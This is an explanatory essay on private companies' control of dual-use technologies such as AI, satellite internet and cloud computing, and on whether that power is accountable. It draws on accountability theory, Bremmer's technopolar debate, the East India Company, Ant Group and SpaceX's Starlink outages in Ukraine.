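# Private control of dual-use general-purpose technology and the problem of unaccountable power

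## What dual-use general-purpose technology is, and what makes power accountable

A small number of companies build and run technologies that armies, governments and whole economies now rely on. The main cases are advanced artificial intelligence (AI), satellite internet and cloud computing (renting computing power and storage from large data centres). Some of these companies are dominated by a single founder. Private control means a company's practical ability to decide how to build a technology, who may use it and when to switch it off. The problem of unaccountable power arises if those decisions affect people who cannot find out how the company made them, contest them or make anyone face consequences for a bad one.

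In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute (2025) urges readers to ask whether the "unaccountable power" of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is good for society, instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. The institute campaigns against the AI industry's present course, and the report calls for resistance to it. The phrase is still worth taking literally because it combines two separate claims, that a company has great power and that it does not answer for it. A company can have great power and be accountable for it, and many companies that answer to almost nobody have little power.

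### General-purpose and dual-use

Economists use "general-purpose technology" for the few inventions that change most of an economy. The standard definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (working paper 1992, journal article 1995). It has three criteria, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate in their comparison of electricity with information technology. The technology must spread to most sectors (pervasiveness), get better over time and so keep lowering costs for its users (improvement), and prompt further inventions, as the electric motor led to the refrigerator and the redesigned factory.

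AI fits all three well. Cloud computing is best seen as the way many organisations now buy an older general-purpose technology, the computer. Satellite internet is the weakest fit. It is arguably just an extension of the internet to ships, farms and battlefields that cables do not reach, but it belongs in the discussion because of who depends on it.

"Dual-use" has a narrow sense in export-control law and a broader one in AI safety. The European Union's 2021 regulation, for instance, covers goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes, and an exporter may need a licence before selling them abroad. In AI safety, the term covers any capability that can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful ends, military or not. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them. A United States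 executive order of October 2023, since revoked, used "dual-use foundation models" in roughly this sense, to mean large models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. In practice, export control concentrates on foreign buyers and what they will do with the product, while the broader sense treats any user as a possible concern, including domestic ones.

Dual-use general-purpose technology is awkward for governments because no single regulator's remit covers all its uses. The same AI model may draft a loan decision, summarise a patient's notes and sort intelligence reports, and no financial supervisor, health authority or defence ministry oversees all three. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes the result as a patchwork of data protection, product safety, consumer protection, competition and national security law, with no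 shared account of who is responsible for what. The paper also argues that the general-purpose label itself has a drawback. On its account, the EU's AI Act treats AI much like electricity, as something whose risk depends on its use, so regulators scrutinise particular applications after the developer has already settled the design. The Act does place some duties on the makers of general-purpose models, so the criticism is about emphasis, but it is reasonable because rules about how a technology is used don't settle who controls it.

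Dual use also gives the state conflicting motives. It needs the technology for its own army and offices, but fears it in the hands of enemies and criminals. As a customer, the state has a reason to go easy on its suppliers. Its fear also gives it a reason to prefer that few companies hold the technology, which makes each of them harder to replace. One symptom, according to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, is that American export controls keep advanced computing power from adversaries, while domestic safety rules do too little about the catastrophic risks it creates at home.

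### Owning, operating and deciding

Different parties often own a technology, operate it and have discretion over its use, though ordinary speech tends not to separate these roles. A defence ministry may own thousands of satellite dishes while a company operates the satellites and decides where the signal reaches. A bank owns the records it keeps in the cloud, but the provider runs the machines and can suspend the account. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, may keep legal rights in it yet be unable to switch off the copies. Discretion matters most for power, and legal ownership is a poor guide to who has it.

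*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) shows that much of this discretion is exercised through terms of service, which can determine what research a customer may do, how long the provider keeps data, and when an account closes. These terms are private contracts, but their effects can resemble those of public rules about access to infrastructure. Marciniak calls this private governance. He thinks it most endangers people's rights when four conditions coincide: the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and no effective review is available. He does not include the provider's size among these conditions. The article is a narrative review that uses examples to illustrate mechanisms, so it explains how the danger arises but does not measure how common it is.

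Companies also have power over the governments that might limit them. Instrumental power is influence gained by deliberate acts, such as lobbying, donating or hiring former officials. Structural power is influence a company has because a government needs its investment or services, even when the company asks for nothing. AI leaders use instrumental power when they lobby for more electricity for data centres, as the AI Now Institute records. Marciniak observes that a few very large buyers of electricity may affect how a region plans its whole grid while remaining free to build in another jurisdiction. This gives them structural power, because an official who wants to keep them will soften the terms without being asked.

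The two kinds of power call for different evidence and different remedies. Lobbying involves meetings, payments and job changes that journalists can find, and disclosure rules can reveal more of them. Structural power leaves much less evidence because nobody makes a request. A second supplier would reduce it much more than disclosure would.

### What accountability requires

People now use "accountability" for almost any virtue in an institution. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European governance, gives the word a narrower meaning that can be checked, which is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is the person or body the actor must answer to, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

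The actor first explains what it did and gives reasons if something went wrong. The forum then questions the actor to test whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and a negative judgement can lead to a fine, a veto, a forced resignation or public disgrace. Scholars dispute whether this last stage is essential. Bovens holds that it is, because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The sanction need not be imposed, and it can come from a body other than the forum. An ombudsman who can only publish findings can still hold an actor to account if a parliament is prepared to act on them.

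Much of what companies call accountability fails this test. Transparency is only a precondition, since publishing a document does not oblige anyone to answer questions. Consultation also differs from accountability, because it gathers opinions before a decision, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. An AI developer that issues a long safety report in its own words, at a time of its choosing, has informed the public, but it is not accountable until a specific body can question the report and the developer can face consequences.

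Voluntary promises are harder to classify as accountability. Bovens accepts that an obligation may be informal or even self-imposed, as with voluntary audits. But he also says that the actor must feel obliged to come forward, rather than free to give whatever account it likes. A company's pledge to admit outside auditors can therefore begin a real relationship of accountability, but that relationship is weaker the more easily the company can drop the pledge. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but his definition doesn't require the actor to be public.

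Forums also face the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. For example, a model developer, a cloud host, a contractor and the office's own staff may all contribute to a welfare office's harmful decision. A forum can respond by holding the whole organisation liable, blaming the person at the top, blaming every member, or working out each individual's share of responsibility. When one founder dominates a company, it is easier to tell who made a decision, but others may still be unable to do anything about it.

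*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two models of whom the powerful should answer to. Under the delegation model, they answer to those who entrusted them with power. Under the participation model, they answer to those affected by their actions. Officials of the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries, see themselves as answerable to the states that set it up, while its critics say it does not answer to the poor people whose lives its loans alter. Both are right under the model they use, but they are judging the Bank by different standards. Arguments about technology companies follow the same pattern, with one side looking at whether a company answers to its shareholders and the other at whether it answers to the people it affects.

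Grant and Keohane then list seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics. The first four rest mainly on delegation, and the other three on participation. Their examples are mostly international organisations. The last column of the table applies the list to a technology company.

| Mechanism | Who holds the power-holder to account | What it might mean for a technology company |
|---|---|---|
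| Hierarchical | Superiors inside the organisation | An executive dismisses a manager |
| Supervisory | A separate organisation with authority over it | A regulator restricts a licence |
| Fiscal | Funders | A public agency withholds money |
| Legal | Courts | A judge awards damages or forbids a practice |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Capital costs more, or customers leave |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Other laboratories stop cooperating |
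| Public reputational | The wider public and peers | The company loses prestige and influence |

A long list of accountability mechanisms can still leave outsiders unprotected. Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect shareholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm at outsiders' expense. Strict accountability to investors may even push a company to treat everyone else worse. States supervise the firms they charter, and their courts can punish them, but Grant and Keohane find little beyond reputation and the market to hold firms accountable outside their home state. Those forces work best on firms with a brand to protect, such as Nike, which anti-sweatshop campaigners targeted. A company that supplies computing power to government ministries has less to fear from a consumer boycott.

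Accountability is only one kind of restraint on power. It judges an act after the event, as impeachment does, whereas a check or balance stops an act in advance by requiring someone else's consent, as a presidential veto does. The difference matters for a technology that can do irreversible harm within hours, because the threat of a later penalty may deter a company, but the penalty cannot undo the harm if deterrence fails.

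### Why good behaviour is not enough

Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop the modern republican theory of freedom, gives a reason to object to a company having all this discretion even if it uses it well. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry sets it out, people are free only if nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Exposure to such a capacity is domination, whether or not anyone ever uses it. The older liberal view, by contrast, holds that people are free to the extent that others don't interfere with them.

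The standard illustration is a slave whose kind master rarely interferes with him. On the older view, the slave is fairly free, and he becomes freer as he learns to keep the master happy. Most people find that absurd, since the slave's life has improved but the master can still do as he likes. Joseph Priestley made the same complaint in 1769 about the lightly taxed American colonies, arguing that the power that took one penny from the colonists could also "compel them to pay the last penny they have". Kindness does not reduce the stronger party's power, and the weaker party has to keep working to stay in favor. A public agency that tones down its criticism of an irreplaceable supplier is in a milder version of that position, even if the supplier has never threatened anything.

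If the stronger party's kindness does not end domination, the remaining remedies are to curb its arbitrary power or to reduce the weaker party's dependency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* entry, Pettit at his most extreme has held that curbing arbitrary power requires external checks that remove the option to interfere, or something equivalent to a deep-seated neurosis. By that standard, a company's own safety policy does very little, because the company can rewrite it.

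Philosophers disagree about when power counts as arbitrary. On a procedural account, power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably control it. On a democratic account, the people subject to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. A strict contract between a cloud provider and a ministry could satisfy the procedural test but fail the democratic one, because the citizens whose benefits run through the provider's servers have no say in it.

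The theory may also count too many people as dominated. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman points out that any strong person could knock down a weaker one, but it seems silly to say that the strong dominate everybody they pass in the street. The best reply is to define domination by what a person can do without risk of punishment, rather than by what is physically possible. Pedestrians are then not dominated, because the law punishes assault. This weaker version suits companies better than Pettit's strictest one, and it ties domination to accountability, because a company dominates people to the extent that it can interfere with them and expect no consequence. The same reasoning applies to the state. Republican theorists have long distinguished *dominium*, domination by private parties, from *imperium*, domination by government, and transferring control from a founder to a minister may only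 replace the first with the second.

### Four questions for any case

These accounts reduce to four questions: who can find out what the company did, who can demand an answer, who can impose a penalty, and who can go elsewhere. The first three follow Bovens's stages. The last comes from the republican concern with dependency, and is strictly speaking a limit on power more than a form of accountability, since a customer can leave without hearing any explanation. Who has each of these abilities matters as much as the ability itself, because the answers may be opposite for an investor and for a person the service ultimately affects.

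The questions can be applied to a regulated electricity company that owns the only wires into a city. It typically has to file its costs and investment plans with a public commission, where consumer groups can read much of the material. The commission can make the company defend its figures at a hearing, and can refuse a price increase or attach conditions to it. Regulators have recently used such powers to deal with the growth of data centres, rather than leaving the network company to decide who connects and who pays. Marciniak cites a new policy in Ireland on connecting data centres to the grid, and special tariffs in Ohio that put more of the risk of new infrastructure on very large users.

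The answer to the fourth question depends on the customer. A data-centre developer unhappy with Ohio's terms can look at another state, but a household cannot switch to another set of wires, so all its protection comes from the answers to the first three questions. The household still depends on the company, but the company cannot cut it off or raise its bill at will, provided the commission stays independent of the company it regulates.

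## The claim that technology companies can outweigh governments

A regulated electricity company answers to its commission because a government can enforce the commission's orders. Several writers doubt that governments still have that power over the largest technology companies. "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Ian Bremmer, head of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, is the best-known expression of this doubt. Bremmer coined "technopolar", modeled on "unipolar" and "bipolar", to describe a world in which a few technology companies rival states for influence.

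People who argue about whether technology companies can outweigh governments often mean different things by "outweigh". A company might have more money than a government, do things the government cannot do for itself, or win an open conflict with it. Bremmer argues mostly from what companies can do, while his critics mostly reply that companies would lose an open conflict, and both may be right.

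### Bremmer's argument, step by step

Bremmer argues in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that the largest technology companies are geopolitical actors in their own right, and that we should start to think of them as similar to states. States have been the main actors in world affairs for nearly 400 years, but he argues that societies and governments now run increasingly on digital infrastructure, and that a handful of companies own a growing share of it. The companies write and enforce the rules in that digital space, which he calls a form of sovereignty, and they pursue their own aims rather than carry out a government's orders. He says their power will grow as more of economic, political and military life moves online.

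Bremmer's main evidence comes from the days after 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the United States Capitol. Facebook and Twitter removed Trump, who was still president, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network the rioters had used. Bremmer contrasts this with Congress and the courts, which he considers powerless to respond. That contrast has weakened, because governments have since used powers that no company has. Federal prosecutors charged more than 1,500 people over the riot, and Trump pardoned nearly all of them when he returned to office in 2025. Still, the companies acted within days and on their own initiative, on a matter as serious as a president's access to the public.

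Bremmer's other example is the Russian intrusion into American government networks that became public in late 2020. He credits Microsoft with finding it before the National Security Agency did. The security company FireEye detected it first, but FireEye was also in the private sector, so the example still supports his point.

The step from control to sovereignty is weak because a company that sets the rules of its own service does so under property and contract law, which a legislature can change. Bremmer partly concedes this. He calls corporations "state creations" and notes that their servers, staff and money are on territory that states control. But he doubts whether governments are able and willing to use that control.

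*The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) extended the argument to AI. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running another AI developer, Inflection AI, at the time. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that a few companies decide what AI models outside China can do, who can use them and where. Because these companies guard their computing power and algorithms, nobody else understands most of what they are building. They add that governments act too slowly, citing the decade or more that the European Union took to regulate earlier digital services. In their view, neither Washington nor Beijing wants to slow its own developers, because each fears falling behind the other more than it fears the technology. They therefore want AI companies to attend international summits and sign agreements on AI, but without the rights of states.

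Suleyman ran a company that would have gained from that proposal, which is a reason to examine it with some care. He and Bremmer also say that AI will develop outside government whether a few companies keep their lead or cheap copies spread until nobody has one. But only the first outcome gives companies power over governments, because in the second the companies lose control too.

### Why Bremmer revised the thesis in 2025

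In 2021, Bremmer sketched three possible futures. Companies might take control of a global digital order, states might reassert themselves in a technological cold war, or a technical elite might take over the work of government. In *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) acknowledged that none of these had quite come about. He now described a world with two poles. In the United States, technology owners increasingly shaped national policy, and in China, the state commanded the companies. His worry had shifted from companies displacing governments to companies joining forces with them.

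Part of the reason was that governments were intervening more in the economy again. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips, subsidised domestic factories and raised tariffs. This hurt companies that relied on open borders, such as Apple, and helped those with close government ties, such as Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. AI and spaceflight also needed state backing to grow, so companies could no longer keep their distance from the US government.

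The reason was also partly political. Some technology owners who had once hoped to make the state obsolete now wanted to run it. Elon Musk, who controls the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, took charge of a federal cost-cutting programme in 2025 while keeping his companies. Bremmer compared this to a "leveraged buyout" of the government but warned that the alliance might not last. Musk left within weeks of the essay and then quarrelled in public with Trump, who threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Because a president could take back Musk's influence so easily, it looks more like political favour than sovereignty.

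The revision still improves the thesis. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer argues that the American and Chinese systems both put control ahead of consent and accountability. If he is right, power can become unaccountable to the public without any company overpowering a government, because a company and a government that support each other have little reason to expose each other's conduct.

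### Schaake's argument does not need giants

In her book *The Tech Coup* (2024), Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, is less concerned with rivalry between companies and states than with companies taking over public tasks without the rules that used to govern them. In a 2024 Stanford HAI interview, also titled *The Tech Coup*, she said that companies' power to act had "almost overtaken that of governments" in the digital realm. This claim is narrower than Bremmer's because it is qualified by "almost" and limited to one realm.

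Schaake gives examples of companies taking on government tasks without the duty to answer for them. The Israeli company NSO Group sells Pegasus, a program for breaking into phones, so anyone rich enough can buy abilities that once belonged to intelligence services. Where the law forbids police to hack a suspect's device, they may hire a company to do it and truthfully say that they do not hack. Journalists can request government records, but a contractor that holds the records may keep them badly or refuse to release them as trade secrets. Schaake proposes a "public accountability extension", which would make a company acting for a government as accountable as the government itself.

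The objection that states could win any real fight is weaker against Schaake's argument than against Bremmer's. NSO is a small firm, and no one thinks it could defeat a government. Schaake only needs to show that officials have handed over power that citizens can then no longer check, and that the officials gradually lose the expertise to take it back.

The word "coup" in Schaake's title fits poorly, because a coup is a seizure of power and most of her cases involve purchases. Kolbe-Guyot, in *Book Review*, notes that Schaake herself blames elected leaders for much of the problem. Kolbe-Guyot first thought the title an overstatement but changed her mind after seeing Musk's role in Washington. She also criticises Schaake for treating two complaints as one: that some technologies are undemocratic by nature, and that some companies behave badly. The distinction matters because a ban on spyware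 would address the first complaint but would not help a ministry that cannot leave its cloud provider.

### Comparing money with money

Claims that companies have outgrown countries usually cite a number. The Taipei Times (2021), for example, called it startling that Microsoft's market value exceeded Brazil's gross domestic product (GDP). This compares a stock with a flow, like comparing the price of one person's house with another person's annual salary. Market value is the price investors put today on all the profits they expect a company to make, while GDP is the value of what a country produces in one year.

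Market value is also unstable, and can fall sharply in a day while a company's servers and engineers stay the same. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 12 per cent of its value in the first trading session after it published its results in October 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

Revenue, like GDP, is a flow, but it includes what a company pays its suppliers. If Amazon buys a lamp for $60 and sells it for $100, its revenue is $100, but it has added only $40 of value. GDP includes only the value added at each stage, so the lamp is not counted twice. The nearest equivalent for a company is roughly its operating profit plus staff pay plus depreciation, the yearly wear on its equipment.

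Microsoft's accounts for the year to June 2021 allow a fairer version of the comparison with Brazil. Revenue was about $168 billion. Operating profit was about $70 billion, and depreciation and similar charges were about $12 billion. The company had some 181,000 employees and reported median pay of around $177,000, which suggests a wage bill of about $32 billion. In billions of dollars:

value added ≈ 70 + 12 + 32 = 114

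Brazil's GDP that year was about $1.67 trillion, so Microsoft's economic output was around one-fifteenth of Brazil's. The wage figure is the least certain part of the estimate, because median pay can differ substantially from average pay, but doubling it would still put Microsoft's output below a tenth of Brazil's.

Even this corrected figure is a poor measure of power, since no government can spend its country's whole GDP, and most of a company's value added goes to its staff and owners. Capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and equipment, is more useful because a few executives direct it each year, much as a government directs its budget. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion in total. The table compares these plans with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's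 estimates of military spending in 2024. Several governments have raised their military budgets since then, so only the rough proportions matter.

| Spender | Purpose and year | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Military, 2024 | 997 |
| The four companies together | Capital, 2026 plan | 720–740 |
| China | Military, 2024 | 314 |
| Amazon | Capital, 2026 plan | 220 |
| Alphabet | Capital, 2026 plan | 195–205 |
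| Microsoft | Capital, 2026 plan | 170 |
| Russia | Military, 2024 | 149 |
| Meta | Capital, 2026 plan | 135–145 |
| Germany | Military, 2024 | 89 |

Meta alone plans to spend more on buildings and equipment in a year than Germany spent on its armed forces. Meta is buying data centres, not military forces, so the comparison is most informative where companies and governments want the same things. These are above all advanced chips and the engineers who can use them, and very few governments can afford to bid as much for them as Meta can.

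Investors also constrain what companies can spend. A government can raise taxes, but a company that spends more than it earns has to persuade lenders and shareholders to fund it. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. If investors lost faith in AI, they could shrink these companies' budgets faster than most parliaments could, but they would do so to protect their returns rather than the public.

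### The East India Company

People who think companies can rival states often cite the East India Company, the English trading company that came to rule much of India. Bremmer says that it and other large companies of the past worked through governments that remained at least nominally in charge, whereas technology companies control a space they created themselves. This is formally true of the East India Company, which traded under a royal charter of 1600 and held its right to tax from the Mughal emperor, but in practice it governed far more completely than any technology company does now.

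The East India Company's forces defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and neighbouring provinces, and within a few years it ran civil and criminal courts there. By the early nineteenth century its army had about 250,000 men. No technology company can tax people who do not buy from it, try them for crimes or send troops against them. A platform ban may matter a great deal to a user, but a farmer in Company Bengal who could not pay his tax might lose his land.

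Large technology companies more closely resemble the East India Company in its position in London. Members of Parliament learned about India largely from the Company and from officers who had returned from India, some of whom bought seats in Parliament. When the Company came close to bankruptcy in 1772, ministers thought it too important to fail and lent it £1.4 million. Modern governments also depend on large technology companies for expertise and services, and find it just as hard to contemplate letting one fail.

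In return for a loan to the East India Company, the Regulating Act of 1773 gave the British government its first real oversight of the Company's rule. An act of 1784 put a board of ministers over the Company's political decisions. Parliament ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The whole process took 85 years, ending when the British state took over the Company's territories and army after the great rebellion of 1857.

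The Company's charter ran for a fixed term, usually twenty years, so its directors had to return to Parliament and bargain for renewal. Legislatures rarely have this advantage today because most companies exist indefinitely once registered, so a legislature that wants new terms has to push for them itself. Satellite operators are a partial exception because they need licences to use radio frequencies. A state takeover is also not always enough to make power accountable. When the government in London took over the rule of India from the Company, it did not answer to Indians either.

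### What states still hold

The political scientist Stephen Walt replied to Bremmer within weeks. In *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), an extract published by the Boston Global Forum, he points out that governments gave companies their limited liability and legal personality. States also control the legitimate use of force. The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government decided to block the sales.

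Daniel Drezner, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, adds that states also have structural power over companies, through what he calls the "structural dependence of capital on the state". The American chip controls of 2022 took effect even though they went against the interests of Apple and Intel. Musk needed Saudi money to buy Twitter, and afterwards had to stay on good terms with several governments at once. Drezner also took the collapse of Meta's share price in 2022 as a sign that corporate power is fleeting. That example now looks weak, since Meta is among the biggest spenders in the table above, but his point about dependence does not rely on it.

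Neither reply fully addresses Bremmer's doubt about whether governments are willing to act. A government with the legal right to break up a company may still hesitate, because its own ministries would stop working if the attempt went wrong. States also differ in their legal authority over a company. Portugal can regulate what Microsoft does in Portugal but, unlike the United States, cannot rewrite the law under which Microsoft exists.

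In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a powerful state can use private global networks for its own ends. They argue that banks, internet companies and manufacturers connect to whichever hub already has the most connections, so traffic concentrates in a few places. Private firms build these hubs for efficiency, with no strategic purpose in mind. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to exploit it, can then watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut off an opponent (the "chokepoint effect").

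A leading case against this claim is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. SWIFT had tried to remain a neutral utility, but governments used it to carry out their policies.

A concentrated industry can strengthen its home state rather than take power from it, because officials need to command only a few firms to affect the whole world. Other governments lose power because they depend on a company that answers to a foreign government, and they may not know which of the two made a given decision. The United States has this leverage, but Farrell writes in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* that it must adapt to a world in which it "isn't the only power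 with technological and economic chokepoints". His example is China's hold on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics.

China has also shown how far a state can go against domestic companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. His payments and lending company, Ant Group, was days away from a share sale worth more than $34 billion, then the largest ever planned. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. Ma largely withdrew from public life, and in 2023 he gave up control of Ant.

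The government easily overpowered Ant, even though the company served around a billion people and handled a large share of China's payments. It was willing to accept the economic damage, including a long slump in Chinese technology shares. But it could not do without such companies indefinitely, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma to a televised meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

The episode is much less useful as a model of accountability. Ant's consumer lending had grown quickly, which gave regulators reasonable grounds for concern. But Ma could not realistically contest the decision in an independent court, and the public could not learn how officials had reached it. In republican terms, state domination had replaced private domination, and Ant's users gained no say in how either the company or the government treated them.

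### Which companies outweigh which states

Whether a technology company can outweigh a government depends less on size than on how badly the government needs the company's service and whether it has legal power over the people, servers and money behind that service. The answer therefore varies by state and by activity.

No technology company outweighs a functioning state in the use of force on that state's own soil. Police can arrest a local manager and seize a data centre. A state is in a weaker position only when its forces rely on equipment they do not control, as Ukraine discovered with SpaceX's Starlink satellite service.

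Companies outweigh most governments in setting the everyday rules of online life, because they decide millions of cases before any official hears of them. China is the clear exception. India and the European Union fall in between, since companies want access to their large markets. Chatham House, a London research institute, notes that Indian authorities often shut down internet access to prevent unrest. But a shutdown only lets a government refuse a service, not obtain one on better terms. The EU has more precise powers, but Bremmer argues that foreign governments now hesitate to act against American technology companies because Washington may retaliate. If so, the companies and the United States together outweigh these governments.

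A few companies know more than any government about what their advanced AI systems can do. The United States and China can still compel the developers on their territory, though doing so does them some harm, as the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic showed. Nearly every other country lacks that option. Bremmer and Suleyman expect that most countries' access to the best models will depend on their relations with a handful of companies and powerful states.

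Poorer countries may depend on foreign suppliers even for basic public functions. In Futurepolis' *A complete(-ish) guide to keeping Big Tech in check*, Schaake gives the example of Kenya, where a French company supplied election technology and public mistrust was high. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the 2017 presidential election after the electoral commission failed to give it full access to the servers that held the results. The court could annul the election, but it could not get the system opened to inspection in time. Schaake blames France and the EU for doing too little to make a European company act in line with their stated support for free elections.

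A company can also outweigh one part of a state while remaining much weaker than the whole. Schaake describes part-time Dutch councillors who had to decide whether to admit enormous data centres while dealing with companies that had large teams of lawyers and consultants. Such companies often bid under another name, so a council may not know whom it is dealing with. The town council in Zeewolde approved a data centre for Meta in December 2021. Two months later the national government suspended permits for new sites of that size, and Meta dropped the plan.

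## Withdrawing a service that others depend on

When Meta dropped its plan for Zeewolde, the Netherlands lost an investment but no service that people there were already using. A company is in a much stronger position once a government has organised part of its work around a service the company can switch off.

Dependence on a service builds up gradually. An organisation adopts the service because it is cheap or better than what it had, then trains its staff and buys equipment to fit. Unlike the seller of a lorry, the supplier keeps running the product after the sale, through software, servers or satellites that it controls remotely, and it keeps some discretion over when to restrict the service. The harm a restriction does depends on what alternatives the user has and how soon it can switch to them. Ukraine's use of SpaceX's Starlink went through all these stages.

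### How Ukraine came to depend on Starlink

Ukraine adopted Starlink in an emergency. A cyberattack at the start of Russia's invasion in February 2022 hit KA-SAT, the satellite network Ukraine had been using, and the country's digital minister asked Elon Musk for help. SpaceX switched on Starlink within days, and the first terminals (the dishes that connect to the satellites) soon followed, as Digi24's *Kievul insistă pentru reînnoirea contractului pentru Starshield* recounts. That left little time to negotiate who could suspend the service, or on what grounds.

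Tens of thousands of terminals now connect troops, ground robots, supply drones and some attack drones along the front, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek summary of Ukrainian reporting. *The Atlantic* found that fewer than 1 per cent of front-line terminals used Starshield, SpaceX's military version, rather than the ordinary commercial service, and that Poland and Germany had bought thousands of commercial terminals nominally for humanitarian use. SpaceX long ignored this, according to the summary in Minval Politika's *Украина нарушила запрет Маска*. Its tolerance helped Ukraine fight, but it also left most of the army in breach of the company's terms as SpaceX reads them, which gave SpaceX a justification for restricting the service whenever it wanted to.

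In March 2025, Musk wrote on X that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, then promised that he never would.

### Kherson and Crimea, 2022

In September 2022, SpaceX reportedly cut coverage that Ukrainian troops were using near Kherson. People often confuse this with another episode that month, when SpaceX declined to provide coverage that Ukrainian troops wanted near Crimea.

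In late September 2022, as Ukraine was retaking land in the south, Musk told a senior SpaceX engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order. Their account comes from a July 2025 Reuters investigation, reprinted in The Asian Age as *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025). Brovko's *Reuters*, a summary for the Ukrainian news site Babel, reports that engineers complied and deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their links and artillery units struggled to find targets. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* reports that a Ukrainian military official told Reuters an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav "stalled entirely". SpaceX called the investigation inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink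 Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

Reuters did not name its three sources, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim that Musk gave the order. The outages are better supported, because Ukrainian officials confirmed them to Reuters and the *Financial Times* had reported Starlink failures near the front in October 2022. But outages along a moving front can also happen without an order to cut service, because SpaceX set coverage by area and its map could lag behind the troops. Ukraine retook both Beryslav and Kherson city that November, so even if the official was right, the setback did not last. No government has said it took part in the decision.

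The Crimea story first appeared in Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk. Isaacson wrote that Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet (Snopes, 2023). Musk replied that there had been no coverage to turn off. He said he had refused an emergency request to turn it on because SpaceX would then have been "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023).

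Isaacson accepted the correction. In posts that KTVZ reproduces, he explained that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea, and that he had mistaken Musk's refusal that night for the original decision. The *Washington Post*, which had published the extract, also corrected it. In its new wording, which The Daily Wire quotes, Musk had disabled coverage near the coast before the attack began.

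*Fortune* thought the correction suggested that Kyiv was trying to draw SpaceX further into the war. That reading is fair, though Isaacson's revised timing relies on what Musk told him. Musk also said in September 2023 that American sanctions barred him from providing service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to do so. Even if American law supported his refusal, he gave the Ukrainians their answer himself while an attack was under way.

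The confusion persists in a November 2026 letter to Musk from two Democratic senators, Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2026). They cited the Kherson investigation to support a sentence about operations near Crimea.

### The Pentagon becomes the customer

The Pentagon took on a formal role in 2023 through the Starshield contract, which dates from 1 September, according to a RAND report cited in Primary Ignition's *White House Ordered Starshield Limits for Ukraine, Officials Say* (2026). Customers order the service through an office of the US Space Force. Ukraine's army began moving communications and drone control to Starshield in December 2024. According to Digi24, Washington agreed partly because the arrangement gave the Pentagon more say over how Ukraine used the network. This seemed to solve the problem of 2022, because a public body now stood between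 Musk and the Ukrainian front.

But the solution was incomplete because Starshield uses the Starlink constellation as its backbone, as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* notes. The US government has bought some dedicated Starshield satellites, but the service in Ukraine still depended on a network that SpaceX ran.

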